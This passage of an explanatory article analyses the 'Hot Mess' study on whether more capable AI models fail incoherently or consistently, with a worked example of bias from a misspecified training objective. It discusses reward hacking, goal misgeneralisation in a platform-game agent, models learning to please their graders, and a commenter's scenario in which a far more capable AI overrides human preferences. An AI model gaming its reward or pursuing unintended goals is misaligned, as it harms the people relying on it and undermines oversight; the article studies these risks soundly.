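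Researchers could directly test whether an agent has a stable aim by changing its circumstances midway through a run. An agent with a stable aim should find another way to reach the same outcome, while one without should reach a different outcome.

An AI could also fall anywhere in the wide range between having a single stable goal and having none. One commenter on RobertM's post agreed that people don't seem to get better at pursuing one grand goal as they learn, and that the first AI smarter than people might be quite incoherent in this sense. The commenter still expected a catastrophe, arguing that it would take only an AI with some preferences about how things should be and far more capability than people. Human preferences may then soon count for as little as those of ants living next to a person.

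Sohl-Dickstein distrusts arguments of this kind. In 2023, he criticized the habit of imagining that one part of a system, such as its intelligence, becomes infinite while everything else stays the same. But his own forecast also assumes, without testing, that inconsistent results across attempts are a sign that the AI isn't pursuing a dangerous goal within any single attempt.

### The two parts of bias

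The researchers do not expect all consistent failures to disappear. Bias combines the gap between a model's average behavior and its training objective with the gap between that objective and what the developers intended. These gaps can partly cancel each other out.

For example, suppose a company wants its chatbot to write answers of about 200 words but trains it with a score that is highest for 300-word answers.

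| | Early model | More capable model |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 260 words | 295 words |
| Gap from the training objective | −40 | −5 |
| Gap between the objective and the intention | +100 | +100 |
| Total bias | +60 | +95 |
| Variance | 2,500 | 100 |
| Total squared error | 6,100 | 9,125 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.41 | 0.01 |

The more capable model is closer to the training objective and varies less, but it is further from what the company wanted. The mistake in the objective was harder to see in the early model, which had not learned the objective well.

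Hägele and colleagues worry about this outcome. They expect variance and the gap from the training objective to shrink toward zero as models become more capable, while a badly chosen objective stays as bad as it was. Where the objective is badly chosen, most of the remaining error would then be consistent. Their forecast of accidents is therefore limited to goals that nobody trained a model to pursue, and they write in the blog post that the pursuit of poorly chosen training goals "remains a problem".

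The "Hot Mess" study therefore concludes that reward hacking and goal misspecification deserve relatively more attention. A danger can deserve relatively more attention without having grown. Suppose wrong goals that arise by themselves account for 40 units of danger, badly chosen training goals for 40, and accidents for 20. If someone halved the first figure because of the study, the share from badly chosen training goals would rise from 40% to 50%. The share from accidents would also rise, from 20% to 25%, so the same reasoning favors more work on preventing accidents too.

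The study contains almost no evidence about misspecified goals. The researchers chose tasks in which they believed the gap between the specified objective and the intended one was close to zero, so they could not measure how that gap changes as models grow. Their recommendation rests instead on the argument that the other dangers will shrink.

The recommendation may be right even if that argument fails. Research on agents that seek reward, and on models trained to exploit flawed scoring, gives separate reasons to worry about training objectives. Developers also have many more chances to misspecify the objective in real training than in an exam, because they often have to score work that has no answer key.

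The two parts of bias are harder to separate in practice than in theory. In the platform game, the coin was always on the right during training, so the agent was rewarded for running right and learned to do that. The agent failed to learn the objective if it was to get the coin, but if the objective was whatever earned points in the training levels, the agent learned it perfectly and the developers had specified it badly. It is similarly hard to say whether a model that learns to please its grader has a goal that people trained it to have.
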